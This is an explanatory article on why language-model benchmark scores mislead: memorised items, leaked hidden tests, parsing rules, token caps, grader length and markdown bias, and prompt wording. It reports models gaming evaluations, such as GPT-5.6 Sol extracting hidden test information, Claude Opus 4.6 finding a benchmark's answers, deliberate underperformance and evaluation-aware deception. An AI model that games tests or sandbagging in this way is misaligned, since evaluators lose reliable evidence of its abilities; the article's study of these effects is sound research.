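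Altering a problem can raise or lower a model's score. *ReverseMath* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) hides one number in a problem, supplies the original answer and asks for the hidden number. The chair question reverses 347 × 86 in this way, and a model that replied "29,842" would be repeating the old answer even though the question already contains it. Some of the 20 open models tested did repeat old answers. On AIME competition problems, DeepSeek-R1-32B fell from 56.8% to 37.5% on the 2024 set, while Gemma 3 12B rose from 14.3% to 46.4% on the 2025 set. A drop in the average score is therefore weak evidence of memorisation unless the wrong answers also match the old ones.

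### Signs of leaked tests in recent models

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested recent models on 89 coding tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark and on versions of those tasks with changed requirements or starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 75.8% of the originals and 62.5% of the altered tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The paper interprets these drops as overfitting to familiar tasks, but Epoch AI says that DeepSWE's developers wrote its tasks from scratch, which limits the chance that solutions were in the training data. The changes may also have made the tasks harder, and the comparison can't separate this effect from overfitting without a model known to be unfamiliar with the originals.

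More specific evidence comes from a model's references to rules that appear only in a test's hidden marking program. The researchers searched Kimi K3.1 Pro's work on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and found apparent references to such rules in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3. One task asked for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. When prompted to list its instructions, the model gave the vocal ranges that the hidden test checked, although the task never mentioned them. Vocal ranges are fairly standard in textbooks, so this example alone doesn't prove that the test had leaked. The paper also cites work by Schaeffer and Räuker, who edited a task to contradict a hidden rule and found that the model kept applying the old one, which a sensible guess about the task wouldn't explain.

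The strongest evidence involves base models, which haven't yet had chat training. Each model received a few solved examples and one test question, and could keep writing after it had answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base continued with other questions from the same test, in order and with their answers. It reproduced 96.3% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, with the reference solutions. One copy kept the original's misspelling "examble". For GSM8K, the figure was 80.1%.

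The paper then marked every reproduced item wrong and recalculated the scores. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first to last among four models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points. The adjusted scores can understate ability, because they give no credit for reproduced items that a model could have solved without remembering the answer. ERNIE's HumanEval score fell from 100% to 3.7% because nearly every problem was marked wrong, and its real ability on that benchmark could be anywhere between the two figures.

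Memory may matter less when the answer options are visible. *From Small to Large* (2026) found that 12 models scored 7.4 points higher on medical questions they could reconstruct than on those they couldn't. The gap was 14.5 points when the options were withheld. It could be smaller with options because they give a model another way to find an answer it doesn't remember. The questions that models can reconstruct may also cover better-known facts, so remembered answers may not explain all of either gap.

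### When the result depends on how cheating counts

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their ability on software tasks by a "50% time horizon". This is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. The tests include more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

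In June 2026, METR (2026) published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, all from the same set of attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In some attempts, the model obtained information about hidden tests, and in another task it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

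An invented example shows how the marking rule can matter so much. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of each length:

| Human time | Solved honestly | Cheated | Failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 hours | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 16 hours | 4 | 4 | 2 |

If cheating counts as failure, the success rate falls from 70% on four-hour tasks to 40% on 16-hour tasks, crossing 50% at about 10 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is still 80% on 16-hour tasks, the longest in the set, so the 50% point can only be extrapolated. If attempts that involved cheating are discarded, four of the remaining six attempts at 16-hour tasks succeed, or 67%, so the 50% point must again be extrapolated, this time from less data.

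The largest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is about 24 times the smallest, but the model's ability is the same in both. Counting cheating as failure may understate that ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

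### Where wording can still matter

An exam header on a multiplication problem doesn't give the model answer options or access to the marking program. It could conceivably help the model recall an answer from training, as Jonnalagadda suggested for Qwen3-235B's gain under a test notice. Otherwise, the model had little to exploit in Ahmed and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, so even a firm finding that accuracy didn't change there wouldn't apply to tests that do give a model something to exploit.

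Recognising a test can lead a model to the answers. In a case Anthropic disclosed in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 identified a web-search benchmark and obtained its answers, according to The Decoder. Models can also deliberately underperform when a prompt gives them a reason to, though Jonnalagadda found no sign of this when models were told only that they were being tested.

Wording can also affect whether a model takes a shortcut that is already available. METR believes that the prompts and the exact task instructions influence how often models cheat. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) directly tested the effect of wording on a milder kind of shortcut, in which a model finds the right answer by searching or guessing instead of deriving it. Across leading models, an automatic judge classed between 8.2% and 44.1% of correct answers to hard science and mathematics problems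 as shortcuts.

One example from Ren and colleagues asks for six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model estimated that the primes must be near 200,162, then tested nearby numbers until it found six that worked. They call this invalid because it bypasses the number theory that the problem was meant to test. The answer is still certain to be right, because a number has only one prime factorisation. Whether the method deserves credit depends on whether the benchmark is meant to measure derivations or final answers. Which of these is scored can affect rankings. GPT-5.5 had slightly more correct answers than Kimi K3 (48.1% against 46.9%), but fewer that the judge accepted as properly derived (38.0% against 41.7%).

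The researchers then added an instruction that discouraged shortcuts and allowed the model to decline. On a set of hard mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 50.6% to 37.3%, and the model declined 27.3% of the time. Correct answers reached by shortcuts fell from 9.4% to 2.1%, which accounts for 7.3 of the 13.3 points lost. The other 6 points came from properly derived answers, which fell from 41.2% to 35.2%, a loss of about one in seven. This split is approximate, because the judge agreed with human experts only about three-quarters of the time and missed many of the shortcuts they found.

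## How should a benchmark score be read as evidence of reasoning ability?

To earn a mark on a benchmark, a response has to contain the right answer, finish before any output cap, and present the answer in a form the scorer can read. The first depends on the model's ability to solve the problem, while the other two depend partly on style and on the test's settings. A score is therefore roughly the product of two shares:

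score = share of answers with correct content × share of those that are complete and readable

Suppose a model works out the right answer to 72% of a set of problems, and the scorer can read 90% of those answers. The score is 0.72 × 0.90, or 64.8%. Now suppose a new prompt includes an instruction to put the answer on a separate last line, and the readable share rises to 98%. The score becomes 70.6%, a gain of 5.8 points, although the model solves no more problems than before. The largest arithmetic gain under exam-like framing in the GPT-OSS-20B experiments was 12.5 points, so a change in readability of this size could account for nearly half of it.

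The share of answers with correct content and the share of those that are complete and readable can also move in opposite directions. If asking for steps raised the first to 76% but lowered the second to 85%, the score would be 64.6%, and the two changes would nearly cancel out.

When a length cap cuts off a response, "correct content" has to mean the answer the model would have reached, which researchers can learn only by rerunning the problem with a higher cap. The formula also leaves out credit for wrong or missing answers. *ABCD* (2026), a study of multiple-choice testing, picks a random answer when a model gives none. With ten options and 10% of responses unreadable, these guesses would add about one percentage point to the score.

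### Finding the answer in the text

Scoring programs usually search for an answer with a fixed pattern. *Inference for Reasoning Models* shows how much the score depends on that pattern. It scored the same Qwen3-8B responses to the 1,319 GSM8K test problems three times, without changing the text.

| Where the program looked | Marked correct | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last number in the response | 1,192 | 90.4% |
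| Number after a fixed marker | 1,159 | 87.9% |
| After phrases such as "answer is", or after an equals sign | 720 | 54.6% |

The third rule often extracted an intermediate result. On the invoice problem, it might take 27,760 from the line "347 × 80 = 27,760" instead of the total. A request to show working adds more lines like that, so under this rule exam wording could lower a score without affecting the arithmetic. The last-number rule, which Ahmed and colleagues used for most of their arithmetic, fails when text after the answer contains another number. It would extract 86 from "29,842 is the total for all 86 chairs".

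Number formats cause similar errors. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) examined the scoring code for a multilingual arithmetic benchmark on Kaggle, a data-science platform, and found that it always treats a full stop as a decimal point. A German reply would give the invoice total of 29,842 as 29.842, which this code would read as a number just under 30.

*BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) measured such losses for 36 open models on 15 tasks. The prompts told each model to end with "Final answer:" and its answer. The researchers marked the responses with a pattern-matching program and with a language model that judged the content. People agreed with the judge on 97.5% of a checked sample. The table shows how many points the program's accuracy scores differed from the judge's, and why.

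| Model | Task | Total difference | From unreadable answers | From failed matching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3 8B | Mathematics, free answer | −5.4 | −0.8 | −4.6 |
| Llama-3 70B | Mathematics, free answer | −30.4 | −29.0 | −1.4 |
| Qwen-3 32B | Multiple choice | −23.8 | −0.5 | −23.3 |
| Gemma-3 4B | Multiple choice | +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Gemma-3 4B | Finding answers in a passage | −30.8 | 0.0 | −30.8 |

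The larger Llama model lost far more than the smaller one in mathematics, so its score understated its ability by more. On multiple choice, Qwen-3 32B fell about 18 places in the ranking of 36 models. The last row shows marks lost to wordiness. Gemma-3 4B followed the required format almost perfectly, but the Gemma models often wrote too much for the program to match with the reference answer. Some of the unreadable answers may also have been unfinished, because each response was limited to 2,048 tokens.

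Better rules recover much of this loss. *ABCD* reports that its main rules could parse about 98% of most models' outputs on MMLU-Pro. But the first rule worked only 70% to 80% of the time for two DeepSeek models, mainly because the models left out spaces.

Leading models still lose marks because of formatting. Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026), in *The IOL-AI Challenge*, tested models on unpublished problems from the International Linguistics Olympiad, in which contestants work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from examples. Answers were scored line by line, so a model that left out one line could lose the marks for every answer after it. The researchers scored the responses before and after a program cleaned up the formatting. The score combines exact matches with partial credit for overlapping characters.

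| Model | Score before | Score after | Correct line format before | Correct line format after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.0 | 75.1 | 92.9% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.2 | 52.2 | 92.9% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 49.6 | 56.4 | 92.9% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 45.2 | 45.2 | 92.9% | 100% |
| GLM-5.2 | 30.5 | 45.0 | 71.4% | 92.9% |

The clean-up moved Gemini 3.6 Flash ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers sent the two highest-scoring leading models to the Olympiad's human jury, so GPT-5.6 Sol would have gone instead of Gemini on the original scores.

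Four of the models had identical format rates both before and after, yet their gains ranged from zero to 14 points. A format rate therefore shows how often a model broke the rules, but not how many marks it lost by doing so. The contest had only 14 tasks, one of which the program couldn't score, so a few repaired answers could change a score a lot.

Some multiple-choice tests score a model by comparing the probabilities it assigns to the letters A to D at one position, instead of having it write an answer. *Inference for Reasoning Models* reports that one such method gave 21.1% accuracy on 1,000 MMLU questions, while three other ways of scoring the same model gave 75.2% to 77.2%. The low-scoring method looked for the letter at the start of the reply, but the prompt format didn't reliably lead the model to put it there. A model can therefore score as if it knew nothing because of how it opens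 its reply.

Researchers can also leave unreadable answers out of the calculation, as *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) did. This does little harm when such answers are rare, and in a hand check of 500 responses, the paper's program failed on only 1.3%. But if a model gets 72 of 100 problems right and 10 of its 28 wrong answers are unreadable, leaving out those 10 raises its accuracy from 72% to 80%. A model can therefore score higher by giving unreadable answers to problems it can't solve.

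### When a cap cuts the answer off

*Inference for Reasoning Models* also ran Qwen3-8B on 512 GSM8K problems with a cap of 256 tokens and then with a cap of 1,024. The higher cap turned 197 wrong results into right ones and none the other way, a gain of 38 points. The model was the same in both runs, but in the first it often ran out of room. A run on the full test set shows where the problem stops:

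| Output cap (tokens) | Responses cut off | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 64 | 100% | 2.3% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.6% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.0% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.2% |

Raising the cap again, from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, changed seven of 1,319 answers and corrected none. On this task, a generous cap removed the distortion, and the average response grew only from 290 to 293 tokens because most responses ended well before the limit.

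These figures come from one model with its reasoning mode off. With that mode on and a cap of 256, every response reached the cap before the reasoning was finished. The model still scored 8.4%, presumably because the program sometimes found the right number in the unfinished text.

The apparent effect of exam wording can depend on the token cap. An extra 90 tokens, about what the rubric added to GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning, would make almost no difference to Qwen3-8B's arithmetic score with a cap of 4,096, but would push more answers over a cap of 256. Two laboratories using different caps could test the same model with the same prompts and reach different conclusions about the wording.

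A token cap is easy to set too low. In *AI4Fire*, Zhao, Xiong and colleagues (2026) first capped models at 200 tokens on a set of wildfire tasks, which cut off one reasoning model on 40 of 196 items. They used a cap of 1,536 tokens for their main results.

A time limit can have the same effect. In the IOL-AI Challenge's open contest, each entry had 30 minutes on one modest graphics chip. Among the 25 teams that tried runs with and without chain-of-thought prompting, runs with it scored 1.55 points lower on average, and none of the top ten entries used it. Sánchez and colleagues attribute this to wasted time and to reasoning text that made answers harder to extract. Teams often changed several things between runs, so the 1.55-point difference is a rough estimate.

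### Graders that prefer length and layout

Open-ended tasks have no single answer for a program to check against, so people or language models grade the responses. According to *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), earlier research found that GPT-4 tended to favour the longer of two answers of similar quality, and sometimes preferred a long answer that was wrong.

Recent measurements differ on how much of this preference remains. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 model graders, including several released in early 2026, on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers. The correlation between the difference in length and the grader's choice was below 0.011 for every grader.

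In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) used pairs of answers designed to differ in only one feature. In 50 pairs, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and a fair grader should have called a tie. Other pairs presented the same content once in plain prose and once in markdown, the notation that produces headings, bold text and bullet points. His measure is the share of pairs in which the grader chose the longer or formatted answer, minus the share in which it chose the other. Norman and colleagues tested the same five models, so the table shows both sets of results.

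| Grader | Preference for longer answer (Soumik) | Preference for markdown (Soumik) | Correlation with length (Norman and colleagues) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 | 0.0035 |

The answer pairs are the more likely reason for the disagreement. Newer models can't explain it, because the graders are the same. In MT-Bench, paired answers differ in accuracy, relevance and other ways as well as length, and those differences could hide a preference for padding. Soumik's pairs keep the content nearly constant, so they are a better test of whether graders would reward exam-style padding. But with 50 pairs, the margin of error can be as large as 0.28, so the results for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 are compatible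 with no preference.

Layout had a larger effect than length for four of the five graders. If ties count as half a win, a preference of +0.76 means that formatted answers win 88% of the time against plain ones with the same content. Two people who judged 30 of these pairs chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the graders chose it 73% to 97% of the time. This matters for exam-like framing because a grading notice made two large Qwen models more formal even when it didn't make their answers longer. None of the five graders is a current leading model, and current ones may have weaker preferences.

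One common correction is a length-controlled win rate. Researchers fit a statistical model of the grader's choices that includes the difference in length, then use it to estimate how often each model would win if the answers were equally long. Suppose the fit gives:

log-odds of winning = 0.1 + 0.5 × length advantage

With a length advantage of 0.6, the log-odds are 0.4, which is a win rate of about 60%. Setting the advantage to zero lowers the win rate to 52.5%. This correction can remove too much, since a longer answer may be better because it contains more information. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* cites a 2024 analysis that attributes most of the advantage of longer answers to this extra information.

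Other corrections change how the grader works. Soumik had graders score each answer against a rubric, reason step by step, and judge each pair in both orders. Agreement with human choices rose by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Better agreement on ordinary pairs doesn't show that the graders' preference for markdown went away. Removing the formatting from both answers before grading would address that preference directly, though some answers, such as tables, are less useful without formatting.

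Expert human graders with a strict marking scheme don't necessarily reward an exam-like style. The Olympiad jury found that the models were wordier than human contestants and included long accounts of their reasoning, which the contest tells people to leave out. Giving an example instead of stating the rule earned no marks. The jury also faulted weaker models for writing "typically" in rules that had no exceptions.

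### What to report beside accuracy

Ahmed and colleagues recommend publishing differences in style alongside accuracy, and scoring format and content separately. Applied to the invented example, with token counts added, such a report might look like this:

| | Exam-like framing | Everyday framing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct content | 72% | 72% |
| Complete and readable, of those | 98% | 90% |
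| Score | 70.6% | 64.8% |
| Average tokens per response | 620 | 410 |
| Tokens per mark earned | 879 | 633 |

The first two rows show that the whole difference in scores comes from the form of the answers. A table with only the scores would wrongly suggest that exam wording made the model better at the problems. The last row shows that the model wrote 39% more text per mark under exam-like framing, so a business that pays by the token might prefer to keep the everyday prompt and fix the program that reads the answers.

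Matched framings roughly double the resources a test requires, and they need a large sample and prompts that ask for the same kind of reply. Scoring form and content separately takes fewer resources because researchers can use responses they already have.

The content score needs a scorer that ignores presentation. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a small model to do this. It agreed with their reference labels on 98.8% of GSM8K responses, compared with 94.4% for the pattern-matching program, and on 93.7% of responses to the harder MATH problems, compared with 73.3%. Most of its training labels came from a larger model, so it may repeat that model's mistakes. *Inference for Reasoning Models* recommends checking any extraction rule against human-labelled answers, and publishing the rule, the cap and the share of responses that reached it.

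Benchmarks should still score format-following separately. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues call it an important ability that shouldn't be confused with mathematical ability or knowledge. Without a separate format score, lenient scoring would hide the replies that a downstream program can't use.

Even a perfect content score measures only the final answers. The Olympiad jury also marked explanations, and found that models sometimes explained the same rule in contradictory ways in different parts of one problem. Gemini 3.6 Flash explained some colour terms with a wrong theory in its early answers, then gave the standard explanation when asked about them directly in a later question. A score has to include some marks for explanations to support a claim about reasoning.

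### Rewriting tests to look like real use

If exam cues change how a model behaves, researchers could try to remove them. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues, 2025) tried this on 371 role-play prompts designed to elicit lies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote seven more natural versions of each prompt, and a probe trained on another model's activations chose the one that looked most like real use. Six models then answered the original and the chosen rewrite, and other models labelled each response honest, deceptive or a refusal. The table gives the number of responses before and after rewriting for four of the six.

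| Model | Honest | Deceptive | Refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 24 → 141 | 205 → 97 | 142 → 133 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23 → 72 | 336 → 204 | 12 → 95 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21 → 50 | 342 → 258 | 7 → 62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 49 → 54 | 291 → 281 | 31 → 36 |

Deception fell by about 25 percentage points on average across all six models after the prompts were rewritten. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to evaluation awareness, but the rewriting also changed the task. One original prompt told the model to play an employee who wanted to avoid blame for missing a deadline. When the manager asked why, Claude stayed in character and invented technical problems. In the rewritten version, a user described the same situation and asked what to tell the manager, and Claude advised honesty. A model could lie in the role-play and give honest advice to the user whether or not it suspected a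 test.

The probe scores also cast doubt on test recognition as the explanation. After rewriting, only 26.4% of the prompts passed the threshold for looking like real use, up from 14.8%. If most prompts still looked like tests, a large change in behaviour probably had another cause. The probe may be responding to layout, as Devbunova found with a similar one, so the scores may have risen because the rewriter was told to remove labels, lists and other formatting.

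Xiong and colleagues call benchmark scores "optimistic upper bounds", but most models were more honest on the rewritten test, so the original made them look less honest. GPT-OSS-20B, whose result is the most relevant to the arithmetic experiments, showed no significant change. This result is weak evidence about exam wording, however, because Xiong and colleagues measured neither response length nor accuracy on problems with a right answer.

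In a small preliminary experiment, a researcher reworded questions from mathematics datasets and asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether each text came from an evaluation. The model could hardly tell the reworded questions from real user prompts. This result is promising for disguising tests, but it doesn't show whether rewording changed the model's accuracy or shortened its answers.

Natural wording can change how hard a question is. In one of the wildfire tasks, models look up records in a database. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the database's exact terms in the questions with plain words, two open-weight models fell further behind four commercial ones. The original wording had apparently given away part of the answer by including the search terms. The plain version may be closer to what a real user would type, but it tests an extra skill, so the two scores don't measure the same skill under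 different framings. Anyone who rewrites a benchmark needs evidence that the new problems are equally hard for a model unaffected by test cues, and none of these experiments provides it.

### The case for using the best prompt

A benchmark designer can reasonably object to disguising test questions as ordinary requests. If the aim is to measure capability, the test should use whatever prompt, format and output cap let the model perform at its best. A safety team checking whether a model could carry out a dangerous task also needs to see its best performance, because a determined user may find a better prompt than an ordinary user would.

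Sánchez and colleagues took this approach with the leading models, adjusting their prompts and answer-cleaning program on an older set of linguistics problems to raise scores before applying them to the new ones. In the open contest, the winning team scored 19.8 using the same underlying model as the organisers' best starting entry, which scored 9.4. The starting entry's score was clearly a poor measure of what that model could do.

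Tuning on separate problems makes this defensible. Choosing the best prompt on the test itself inflates the score through luck. Suppose ten prompts all have a true accuracy of 70%, and a researcher tries each on a different set of 100 problems. The best of the ten will score about 77% on average. Using the same problems for every prompt reduces the inflation but doesn't eliminate it.

The setup being tested must also be one that someone could use. Sánchez and colleagues combined four mid-sized open models by taking each task's answer from the model that scored highest on it. The combination scored 33.5, about 10 points above the best single model. They describe this as a ceiling, but no user could reach it, because choosing the right model for each task required the answer key.

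A fair comparison also requires equal effort on each model's prompt. If a developer tunes the prompt for its own model and uses a standard one for competitors, the gap in their scores partly reflects the tuning. A claim that one model reasons better should therefore include a description of how much work went into each prompt. When these conditions are met, a best-prompt score is sound evidence of capability, but it isn't a measure of the accuracy that ordinary users will get.

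### Reading scores under one wording or both

A score measured only under exam wording is evidence of a lower limit on capability. A model that scores 70.6% can solve about that share of similar problems, provided that few of its correct answers came from guesses, visible answer options or remembered solutions. The score doesn't measure how well the model does when a user types a short request. The model could do worse without the format instructions, or better if the exam wording had made its answers exceed the length limit.

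A score measured only with everyday wording is better evidence of ordinary performance, as long as the prompts resemble what users write and the scoring program accepts what users would accept. A high score also shows capability, since the model reached it without special help. A low score is ambiguous because the model may be unable to solve the problems, may have answered too quickly, or may have given right answers that the scoring program couldn't read. For example, a model could score 64.8% by getting 72% of the answers right with 90% of those readable, or by getting 65% right with nearly all of them readable.

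With both scores, a reader can compare them, but the comparison has a clear meaning only if the report also separates content from form. Assuming that the differences are larger than the margin of error:

| Score | Correct content | What it suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Higher under exam wording | About equal | Exam answers are easier to score, with no sign of better problem-solving |
| Higher under exam wording | Higher under exam wording | Exam wording draws out ability that everyday prompts leave unused |
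| About equal | Higher under exam wording | Better answers, offset by cut-off or unreadable ones |
| Higher under everyday wording | About equal | Exam answers are too long or too elaborate for the scorer |
| Higher under everyday wording | Higher under everyday wording | Exam wording interferes with solving the problem |

In the second and third rows, the content figure under exam wording is the better estimate of capability, and the everyday score is the better guide to what users will get. The second row doesn't show that the model recognised a test, because asking for steps could have produced the same gain.
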